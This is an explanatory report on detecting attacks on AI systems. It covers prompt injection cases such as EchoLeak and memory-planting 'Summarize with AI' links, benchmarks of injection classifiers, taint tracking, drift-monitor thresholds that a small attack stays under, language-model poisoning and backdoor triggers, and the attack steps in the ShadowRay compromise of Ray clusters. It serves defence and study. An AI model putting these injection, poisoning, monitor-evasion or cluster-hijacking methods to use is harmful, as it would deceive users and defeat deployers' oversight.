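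Korman's request resembles the EchoLeak email's instruction not to mention its source. Nobody has shown that the EchoLeak instruction also emptied the audit record, but a missing entry would not have proved that Copilot never read the email. Customers can also lose these records through their own settings. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot activity will be missing from a customer's monitoring, with no alert, if the customer hasn't subscribed to the audit feed that carries it.

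Aim found EchoLeak by attacking Copilot, not by reading logs, so the case has no detection time to measure. The four months are how long Microsoft took to fix the flaw after learning of it.

### Links that plant lasting preferences

Many assistants now keep memories, such as a user's preferred writing style, and apply them in later conversations. Most also accept links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some companies combined the two features in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks for a recommendation.

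Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers discovered it while studying prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). They reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package that generates the buttons and is advertised as a way to build a site's "presence in AI memory".

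These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Email traffic also gives a partial view, since mail logs don't record readers who find the button on a website.

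Three records can help establish whether an attempt succeeded. The email log shows that the link arrived, a click log shows that somebody opened it, and the assistant's list of saved memories shows whether the instruction was saved. Microsoft published queries that search the first two for links to well-known assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". These queries would also match a colleague's link that asks an assistant to cite its sources, and Microsoft gives no false-positive rate. The saved memories belong to the user's account with the assistant, so the employer's security team may have to ask the employee to check them.

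Microsoft's queries can also miss older clicks, because they cover a week by default and can go back only 30 days, while a planted memory can last much longer. A company that searches in June for a link an employee clicked in March would find nothing, even if the assistant were still acting on the memory it planted. The 60 days are the length of Microsoft's own search. Microsoft doesn't say when the practice began, so it's unclear how long it took to notice.

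### How common injections are on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches, partly by hand. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages. The rest came from sources such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two other search services, which index devices and servers connected to the internet, brought the total number of injections to about 15,400.

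Only 13 of these injections were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish, and about 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Another 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. A deployer that converts pages to plain text may be removing structure that helps a model recognise a hidden comment. The trials covered only summaries, so they don't show what an agent with access to email or files would do.

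Google ran a similar scan, matching known phrases, classifying the results with its Gemini model and then checking them by hand. It found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, along with a few crude attempts at theft or deletion. The malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 archives, but Google gives no absolute count, and the increase would mean little if the starting number was small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated coordinated campaign, though it took shared templates across websites as a sign of organised tooling.

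A detector would have very low precision against attacks this rare, as in the earlier base-rate example. For every million pages, the archive contained about eight with injections, while a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A particular agent may encounter more attacks than a random sample of the web would suggest, especially in its email. Neither scan covered email, so neither would have found EchoLeak.

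### Classifying incoming text

The simplest detector is a classifier that reads each document or tool result before the model does. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives the text a score between 0 and 1, and the surrounding software drops the text or stops the task if the score exceeds a threshold. Some classifiers split a long document into pieces and use the highest score. Others read only the beginning, often the first 512 tokens, so they would miss an instruction on the last page of a contract.

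Liu (2026) tested 15 openly available classifiers in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. To get tool results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running any model. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, while τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted published attacks in the same simulated environments, repeated the calls and treated any result that changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, consisted of emails, tables and answers about code with attacks inserted.

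The table covers five of the classifiers. The first column of figures shows the share of harmless AgentDojo results that each classifier flagged at its default threshold. The other columns show recall after Liu set each threshold to allow 1% false positives.

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
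| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. Liu found a likely reason in PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of the ones containing attacks absent from its training data. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both sets of agent tasks.

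False alarms do more damage than the percentages suggest, because a task usually involves several tool results and one alarm can stop it. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results but would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. In one case it gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Even a rate of 1% adds up. If an agent reads 50 results during a task and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

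1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Results from other evaluations differ widely, even for products from the same company. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) measured 88.8% recall and 7% false positives for a ProtectAI classifier on documents retrieved to answer questions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the second version of ProtectAI's classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections, with 4.2% false positives. A Deepset classifier in the same study caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. Both papers also present their own, better-performing detectors, so their comparisons are less independent than that of Liu, who offers no competing product.

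Liu's figures probably still overstate how well detection would work in deployment. The 1% threshold came from the same harmless results used in the test, but a deployer has to choose a threshold in advance. Attackers who adapt to a detector also evade it much more often than fixed test sets suggest.

### Checking actions against the request

A second approach checks the agent's actions. The software stores the user's request before the agent reads anything else. When the agent proposes an action, another model receives the request and the steps so far and judges whether the action serves the request. If it doesn't, the software blocks the action or asks the user. In the earlier example of the supplier's contract, the employee asked only for a summary, so a search for the price list and an email to a stranger should both fail the check.

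*LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Meta's open-source protection for agents, which includes such a check. In Meta's own test on AgentDojo, the check cut the share of successful attacks from 18% to 3%, with little loss of useful work. This 83% reduction isn't the same as recall, because many of the attacks would have failed anyway.

Liu tested a simpler version, in which a general-purpose model saw the user's request and one tool result and judged whether the result was trying to make the assistant do something else. At 1% false positives, two such judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent tasks, fewer than the best classifiers. One of them caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu used only one wording for the judge's instructions, and the wording can greatly affect the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four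 wordings for a judge that screened text for injections, and recall ranged from 11% to 93% while false positives rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

An attacker can also get past this check without giving any instruction. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that reads a false claim about a competing product while choosing software to install, and so installs the product the attacker prefers. The check does not flag the installation because the user asked for it, even though the agent based its choice on false information.

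Links that plant memories put their instruction in the user's own message, so a check that the assistant's actions follow from that message would not flag the saved memory.

A strict check can also block instructions that a task requires, such as the steps for installing a program, because legitimate documents contain instructions too. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and found that defences reduced obedience to irrelevant instructions mostly by also suppressing information the agents needed. *AgentDyn* (2026) added helpful instructions and less predictable tasks to its test environment, where nearly all defences with almost perfect results on older tests did poorly.

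### Tracking untrusted data

The third kind of detector ignores wording and follows where data came from, a method known as taint tracking. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes one such system, FIDES. It attaches a label to every message and tool result, for example "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent reads something new, the label on the conversation becomes

ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ ℓₙ

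where ℓ is the old label, ℓₙ is the label of the new item and ⊔ combines them by keeping the restrictions of both. If either item is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Everything the model then writes inherits this label, including the arguments of its tool calls. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the software checks the label against a policy.

In the contract example, the supplier's file is untrusted, so the model's next reply is untrusted too. A policy could therefore stop the email however the attacker phrased the hidden passage. A similar policy could have stopped EchoLeak. The outside email would have made Copilot's answer untrusted, the internal files would have made it confidential, and the software could have refused to load an outside image from such an answer.

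But one untrusted document taints everything after it, so an employee who asks the assistant to read the contract and email a summary to a manager would trigger the same rule. More permissive systems therefore try to work out which inputs influenced each output. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats influence as the central question, because data can lead to an unsafe action without containing anything that looks dangerous.

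Estimating influence introduces errors. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested its tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios and reported 13 missed cases and 16 false alarms, compared with 92 and 106 for FIDES. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved information that the agent had reworded over several steps or reused in a later session. Its false alarms mostly came from outputs that only shared a topic with an untrusted source. NeuroTaint's developers also built the test, and no independent evaluation has confirmed the result.

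Tracking also depends on labeling text correctly when it first enters the assistant. A prompt filled in by a link looks like something the user typed, unless the assistant records that it came from a web address. If the assistant then saves a memory from that prompt, it has to save the label as well, or the planted preference will look trustworthy in the next conversation.

### Detection or limits by design

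Because of these weaknesses, many security researchers argue that detection can't be the main defence. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak used all three, and a deployer that removes any one of them prevents the theft without having to recognise the attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend that assistants answer from internal sources by default and use outside messages only when the user asks. An assistant that never used outside emails to answer questions about internal projects would have been immune to EchoLeak.

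Arithmetic supports this view. Suppose an attacker sends ten differently worded emails to a company whose detector catches 82% of them, roughly the best AgentDojo result in Liu's test. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%

The attacker needs only one success, and emails cost almost nothing to send. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accepts that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and for all.

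But the same ten emails would also produce about eight alerts. A detector that is too weak to keep an attacker out may still warn a company of the attack, if an analyst can tell those alerts from false ones.

Limits built into an assistant's design can also make it much less useful. CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind, prevents untrusted data from influencing an agent's plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn's tasks because it needs extensive policies for each set of tools. The paper cites earlier results in which no attack against CaMeL succeeded on those tasks, but the agents didn't complete any of the tasks either. Better policies might improve that result. Still, people buy office assistants largely to combine outside messages with internal files, and strict separation forbids this.

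Design limits can have gaps too. Microsoft's link filter and list of approved domains didn't depend on recognising a malicious email, and both would have stopped EchoLeak if they had worked as intended. But the filter missed some link formats, and the list included a service that would contact any server. A deployer that has limited its assistant's permissions therefore still needs records to check whether those limits work. Reddy and Gujral favour design limits but also advise companies to log prompts, sources and outgoing traffic.

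These logs have to go back far enough to cover the period when an attack worked. Aim had a working attack in January 2025, and customers learned of it on 11 June. A company that could search only the previous 30 days could have looked back to 12 May. Microsoft deployed its fix in May, so the search would have covered few, if any, of the days when the attack still worked.

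## Drift monitoring of a predictive model: Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor

The main threats to predictive models, such as those that score card payments for fraud, are evasion, through altered inputs, and data poisoning, through planted training data. Prompt injection doesn't work on these models because they don't follow written instructions. Teams commonly monitor them for drift, because a model tends to become less accurate when its inputs stop resembling its training data. Drift monitoring is designed to protect quality, but it might also reveal attacks, since they change the data too.

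Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor is a well-documented drift monitor that launched in December 2019. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) reports customers in finance, car making, telecommunications and retail. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes an open-source replacement that works in much the same way.

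### From a captured payment to an alert

Suppose a bank hosts a fraud model on Amazon's servers. Monitoring it takes four steps:

1. **Capture.** The server saves each payment's input values and the model's score, then uploads them to the bank's storage in hourly folders.
2. **Baseline.** A job reads the training data and calculates statistics for each feature, meaning each input column, such as the amount. These include the mean, the range and the share of missing values. The job also proposes limits, which the bank can edit.
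3. **Comparison.** A scheduled job calculates the same statistics for recent payments and compares them with the baseline. The bank might run it every hour or once a day.
4. **Alert.** If a statistic crosses its limit, the job reports a violation. It can also notify an engineer or start retraining the model.

AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)* lists six kinds of violation: a changed data type, too many missing values, a missing column, an extra column, unfamiliar categories, and a distribution that has drifted from the baseline. A careless attacker might cause one by sending text where the model expects a number. The report would then show the column and the failed check, but not who sent the data or whether it was an attack.

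The captured data can also have gaps. If the bank captured only 10% of payments to save storage, it would keep no copy of about 90% of an attacker's inputs. According to AWS's *Model Monitor FAQs*, capture stops when the server's disk is too full, so a flood of requests could in principle interrupt it. The standard version of Model Monitor handles only tabular data. For an image classifier, it can measure the labels the model produces but not the pixels an attacker would alter, as AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* explains.

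### How much traffic it takes to trigger an alert

A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of data in each bin with its share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the reference share of bin i and aᵢ is its current share. The index is zero if no share has changed. Analysts usually treat 0.1 as a sign of moderate change and 0.2 as a sign of large change.

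Suppose the bank divides payment amounts into ten bins, each with 10% of the reference payments. Honest customers continue to fill the bins evenly, but an attacker's payments all fall into one of them. If the attacker sends a share f of all traffic, that bin's share rises to 0.1 + 0.9f, and each of the others falls to 0.1(1 − f). The formula then simplifies to

PSI = 0.9f × ln((1 + 9f) ÷ (1 − f))

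| Attacker's share of traffic | Share in the attacker's bin | Share in each other bin | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 19% | 9% | 0.067 |
| 20% | 28% | 8% | 0.23 |

The index would reach the first alert level when the attacker's payments made up about 12.5% of traffic, and the second at about 19%. No other arrangement of these payments across the bins would raise the index more. If the attacker spread the payments evenly, as honest customers do, the index would stay at zero.

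Amazon's replacement uses this index, but Model Monitor itself doesn't. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* says that for numerical features it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |G(x) − F(x)|

F(x) is the share of baseline values at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for current values. Customers can also choose a version for scarce data, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples. For categories, such as the type of shop, they can choose a largest-gap measure or a chi-squared test. The default threshold is 0.1.

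The default threshold sets a minimum size for any attack that the simple version of this measure can detect. If the honest traffic still matches the baseline, and H is the distribution of the attacker's inputs, then G = (1 − f)F + fH. It follows that

D = f × max |H(x) − F(x)| ≤ f

The gap can't exceed the attacker's share of traffic, so an attacker who sends less than 10% of the payments can't cross the default threshold on any feature, whatever values they send. The bank could lower the threshold to 0.02, but paydays and sales would trigger many more alerts.

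The replacement can be even less sensitive, because it also counts how many features have drifted. By default, one version alerts only when more than 30% of features have drifted. A lighter version alerts when more than 5% have drifted, or when a feature the customer has marked as critical drifts. An attack that shifted two of a model's 20 features would trigger only the lighter version.

The length of the comparison period also affects the index. If 2,000 of the 10,000 payments in one hour come from an attacker, an hourly job would compute an index of 0.23. In a daily job, the same 2,000 would be only 0.8% of 240,000 payments, and the index would be about 0.0006. Hourly comparisons are better at catching bursts, but an attacker can make the payments harder to detect by spreading them over a week.

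### Evasion with one payment

A thief may need only one approved payment, and one altered payment among 10,000 would add less than a ten-millionth to the index in the example above. The payment may not look unusual either, since the thief is trying to resemble an honest customer. If the model often refuses large purchases made at night, for example, the thief can make a moderate purchase at midday.

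Model Monitor's standard drift check also compares each feature separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of common values, such as a normal amount, a popular shop and a busy hour that together don't fit the cardholder. A thief who has to test many payments to find one that works may leave a recognisable sequence, but detecting it requires comparing individual queries, as the stateful detectors described earlier do.

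Measuring drift separately for different parts of the traffic can reveal attacks that are hard to detect in the total. Suppose an attacker sends 100 of an hour's 10,000 payments, all through one online shop that normally handles 100 an hour. If the attacker's payments again fall into one bin, they make up 1% of the total traffic and give an index of 0.0009. They make up 50% of the shop's traffic, where the index is about 1.1. AWS suggests calculating the replacement's accuracy measures separately by gender, age band or region to detect unfair treatment. A bank could do the same for drift, grouping payments by shop or account age.

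But small slices vary a lot by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, random variation alone produces an average index of about 9 ÷ n, where n is the number of payments in the slice. This is 0.045 for 200 payments but 0.18 for 50, which is close to the higher alert level. A bank that checked 1,000 shops every hour would also make 24,000 comparisons a day, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would give it 24 false alarms a day to investigate.

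Nigenda and colleagues name fraud, spam and phishing as adversarial areas where the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answer changes quickly, so teams have to redesign features and retrain often. Retraining can restore accuracy even if nobody establishes whether an attacker caused the decline. Retraining automatically after a drift alert is also risky, because if an attacker caused the drift, the new training data would include the attacker's inputs.

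### Poisoning with very few examples

The baseline usually comes from the model's training data. If an attacker has already poisoned that data, the baseline includes the poison, and live traffic may match it. A team could compare each new training set with an older one it trusts, but with the default threshold, poison that makes up less than 10% of the new set still can't trigger an alert by itself.

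Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that much less than 10% can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random.

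Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the behaviour was writing nonsense. Souly and colleagues measured the nonsense by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

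With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Crossing Model Monitor's default threshold would take 10%, more than 60,000 times that share.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

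The experiment has important limits. The backdoor triggered a simple behaviour, writing nonsense, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to find a way to get them in.

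Later results are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that tests on clean inputs did not reveal them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that makes a model favour one name over another without a trigger. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore unlikely to be universal, and none of these experiments used a fraud model.

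Records of where data came from are more useful here than statistics about its distribution. A bank that retrains its model on customers' fraud reports can store who submitted each report and when, limit how many examples any one source contributes, and hold back reports from new accounts. If it later finds a poisoned example, it can remove everything from that source and retrain. An attacker can get around the limit by using many sources, as the distillation campaigns used many accounts, but this takes more work and may leave links between the sources.

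### Looking for hidden triggers

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to name a country's capital correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker poisons part of the training data so that the model agrees with the user whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the question starts with that phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so checks of average quality would miss the backdoor.

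Teams can also test a deployed model with canary inputs, which are fixed inputs with known correct answers that they submit at regular intervals. A bank might keep 500 confirmed frauds out of its training data and run them through every new version of its model. If one version catches 450 and the next only 400, the team should find out which frauds the new version now misses and what they have in common. Canaries can reveal a replaced model file or poisoning that weakens the model broadly. They won't reveal a hidden trigger unless one of the canaries happens to contain it.

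Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack is a scanner that searches the model itself for triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner gets the model to produce this memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each word receives. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

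Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05). The scanner was also less reliable on backdoors with more varied effects. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a poisoned model outputs its trigger when it generates text without a prompt. The trigger was a prompt that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model produced related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's starting point, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning or style are harder to recover than a repeated string.

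Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity as it processes each request. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch languages after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which a defender usually can't do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier work in which a simple classifier of internal activity, trained without seeing the trigger, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

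If such a classifier works outside the laboratory, a team could run it on live requests and get an alert when somebody uses a backdoor, even one that no scan has found. Scanning and internal monitoring both require access to the model's internals. An organisation that runs its own model has this access, but one that rents a model normally has to rely on the provider.

### Labels that arrive late

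Model Monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happened. The bank attaches an identifier to each payment and later uploads a label (fraud or legitimate) under the same identifier. A job matches the two and calculates measures such as precision and recall. Because labels take time to arrive, the bank has to set the job to analyse older payments.

Suppose a thief finds a way past the model on 1 March and gets 50 payments a day approved. If cardholders dispute each payment after 30 days, the first disputes arrive on 31 March, when the thief has already made 1,500 payments. If the bank treats payments as legitimate until cardholders dispute them, the model's measured accuracy in March will be higher than its true accuracy.

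The choice of measure can hide the problem for longer. AWS's replacement alerts by default when accuracy falls below 0.80. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate and would never trigger that alert. The replacement also checks F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The default alert level for F1 is 0.70. If precision stays at 90%, recall can fall from 90% to about 58% before F1 crosses that level, and the model would then be missing more than four times as much fraud as before. The defaults are for sample code, and AWS expects customers to adjust them, but a bank that left them unchanged would have little protection.

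Another check in Model Monitor doesn't need labels. It ranks the features by their influence on the model's predictions, compares this ranking with the one from the training data, and raises an alert if the resulting score, which is at most 1, falls below 0.9. A change in the ranking can be a sign of falling accuracy before any disputes arrive. But the ranking reflects the traffic as a whole, so a few successful evasions would hardly affect it.

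### What an alert leaves open

Even a correct alert doesn't show why the data changed. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a lender that made the age field optional on its application, which caused a violation when applicants began to leave it blank. A fraud ring that submitted thousands of forged applications without ages could cause the same violation. In another example, falling interest rates made a loan model less accurate because applicants could afford larger loans. An attacker who had learned to get bad loans approved could also lower the model's measured accuracy.

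To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at who sent the unusual inputs. If the blank ages come from thousands of long-standing customers on the day the lender changed its form, the cause is probably innocent. If they come from 40 accounts opened in the same week, an attack is more likely. Model Monitor stores the model's inputs and outputs, but the account histories and network addresses are usually in the application's logs. The identifier on each request can connect the two if both systems record it.

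The deployer holds all these records, so it is well placed to investigate, but it may have nothing to prompt it. The successful detections that Nigenda and colleagues describe all had ordinary causes rather than attacks, so there is no detection time from a real attack to report. At best, an hourly job could catch a large change in the inputs within an hour or two. The job starts after the hour ends, with a random delay of up to 20 minutes to spread the load on Amazon's servers. Damage that appears only in the labels can't be detected until they arrive.

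There is also little evidence of how well such tools work in practice. Nigenda and colleagues measured the benefit of retraining only when needed, the load that data capture places on servers, and the reliability of alerts about bias, but they didn't simulate an attacker. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

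## Stolen computing power: the attacks on Ray clusters

Intruders can profit from an AI system by using the machines it runs on, without touching its model. Well-documented cases involve Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, over many machines. The American company Anyscale develops Ray, and Uber, Amazon and OpenAI, among others, use it. A group of machines that Ray controls is called a cluster, and each machine in it is a node.

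In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that attackers had taken over Ray clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by running calculations). Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0*, by Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz, described a second campaign by different attackers.

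### An interface that runs any command

An engineer starts work on a cluster by sending a job to Ray's Jobs API, which normally listens on network port 8265. A job can contain any command. Until November 2025, the open-source version of Ray had no built-in way to check who sent it, so anyone who could reach the port could run their own code. According to Ray's *Security* page, users have to restrict access themselves, because Ray doesn't distinguish a job that installs an intruder's software from a legitimate experiment.

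The second campaign shows how attackers used this:

1. They sent Ray servers across the internet a job that made the machine contact a domain they were watching. Any machine that made contact had run the command, so they knew they could control it.
2. They sent a longer job that counted the cluster's processors and claimed 60% of them.
3. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every node.
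4. They added a scheduled task that downloaded their latest script from GitLab, a site for sharing code, every 15 minutes.
5. They ran the mining software under a false name and used some of the clusters to find more victims.

The attackers didn't need a stolen password or a programming error for any of these steps.

### Whether it was a vulnerability

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex disclosed five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them but disputed that the fifth, the missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022), was a flaw.

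Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why Ray had no built-in authentication. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale held that outsiders must be blocked by network controls outside the cluster. It also feared that users would rely too much on built-in authentication and neglect those controls. It nevertheless promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of protection.

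Critics objected to Ray's defaults. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security told eSecurity Planet that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate network unless a user allowed them. Oligo found that many ready-made setups for running Ray in the cloud made the dashboard, which includes the Jobs API, listen on every network interface on the machine. Anyscale had documented the danger, but a user who copied one of these setups could open a cluster to the internet without deciding to.

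Anyscale added authentication in November 2025, days after Oligo's second report. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that when users switch the feature on, each request must carry a secret token. The off-by-default setting was also registered as a vulnerability, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the issuing body withdrew the entry because the setting was consistent with Anyscale's security model. The tokens were still optional in August 2026. Ray's current documentation says that version 2.61 requires them on every cluster unless the user opts out.

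### What the attackers took

Computing time was the most visible loss. Oligo estimated in 2024 that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. This is a rental value, not a measured loss. Oligo noted that a single machine with graphics processors could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent from Amazon, but most victims probably had cheaper machines. One cluster in the second campaign had more than a thousand nodes and would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent, or at most about $4,000 per node.

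The exposed credentials may have been worth more than the computing power. Oligo found passwords for live databases, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace a company's published model with a harmful one. The job histories also showed that attackers had repeatedly read the file in which Linux stores scrambled passwords.

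The evidence that attackers stole models and data is weaker. In the second campaign, one server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could have copied these files, but not that they did. They also report that the attackers took database credentials and used some clusters to flood other websites with connections.

### How many clusters, and for how long

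Oligo's 2024 report mentions thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 exposed hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. The figures may be compatible, since one dashboard can control many nodes and some owners may have closed their ports after Oligo warned them. "Thousands" probably refers to machines, not victim organisations.

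Lumelsky and Elbaz say in one passage that more than 230,000 servers were exposed by November 2025, and in another that more than 200,000 were. They describe the increase as tenfold but also say they saw only a few thousand in 2024, which would make it much larger. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that "a portion" were vulnerable or compromised but don't say how many.

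Oligo says that some machines in the first campaign were compromised for at least seven months. It bases this on an internet address that had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, which shows only that someone could have reached the machine. The oldest miner Oligo could date was installed on 21 February 2024, about a month before the report. MITRE's *ShadowRay* also gives September 2023 as the start, but it takes the date from Oligo. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that activity in the second campaign could have begun in September 2024, about 14 months before they noticed it.

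According to the published accounts, Oligo discovered both campaigns, not the victims. Much of its evidence came from job histories on the compromised dashboards, which the owners could have read at any time. Researchers could apparently read the histories too, because the dashboards lacked authentication.

### Which records showed the attack

The table lists the traces the attackers left, mainly in the second campaign, and how they tried to hide them. The last row is an inference, because Oligo did not publish any victim's bill.

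| Record | Sign of the attack | What made it harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's job history | Jobs that no employee submitted | Encoded commands |
| Processor use | High load at all hours | A limit of about 60% |
| List of running processes | Mining software and remote-control connections | Names copied from Linux system processes |
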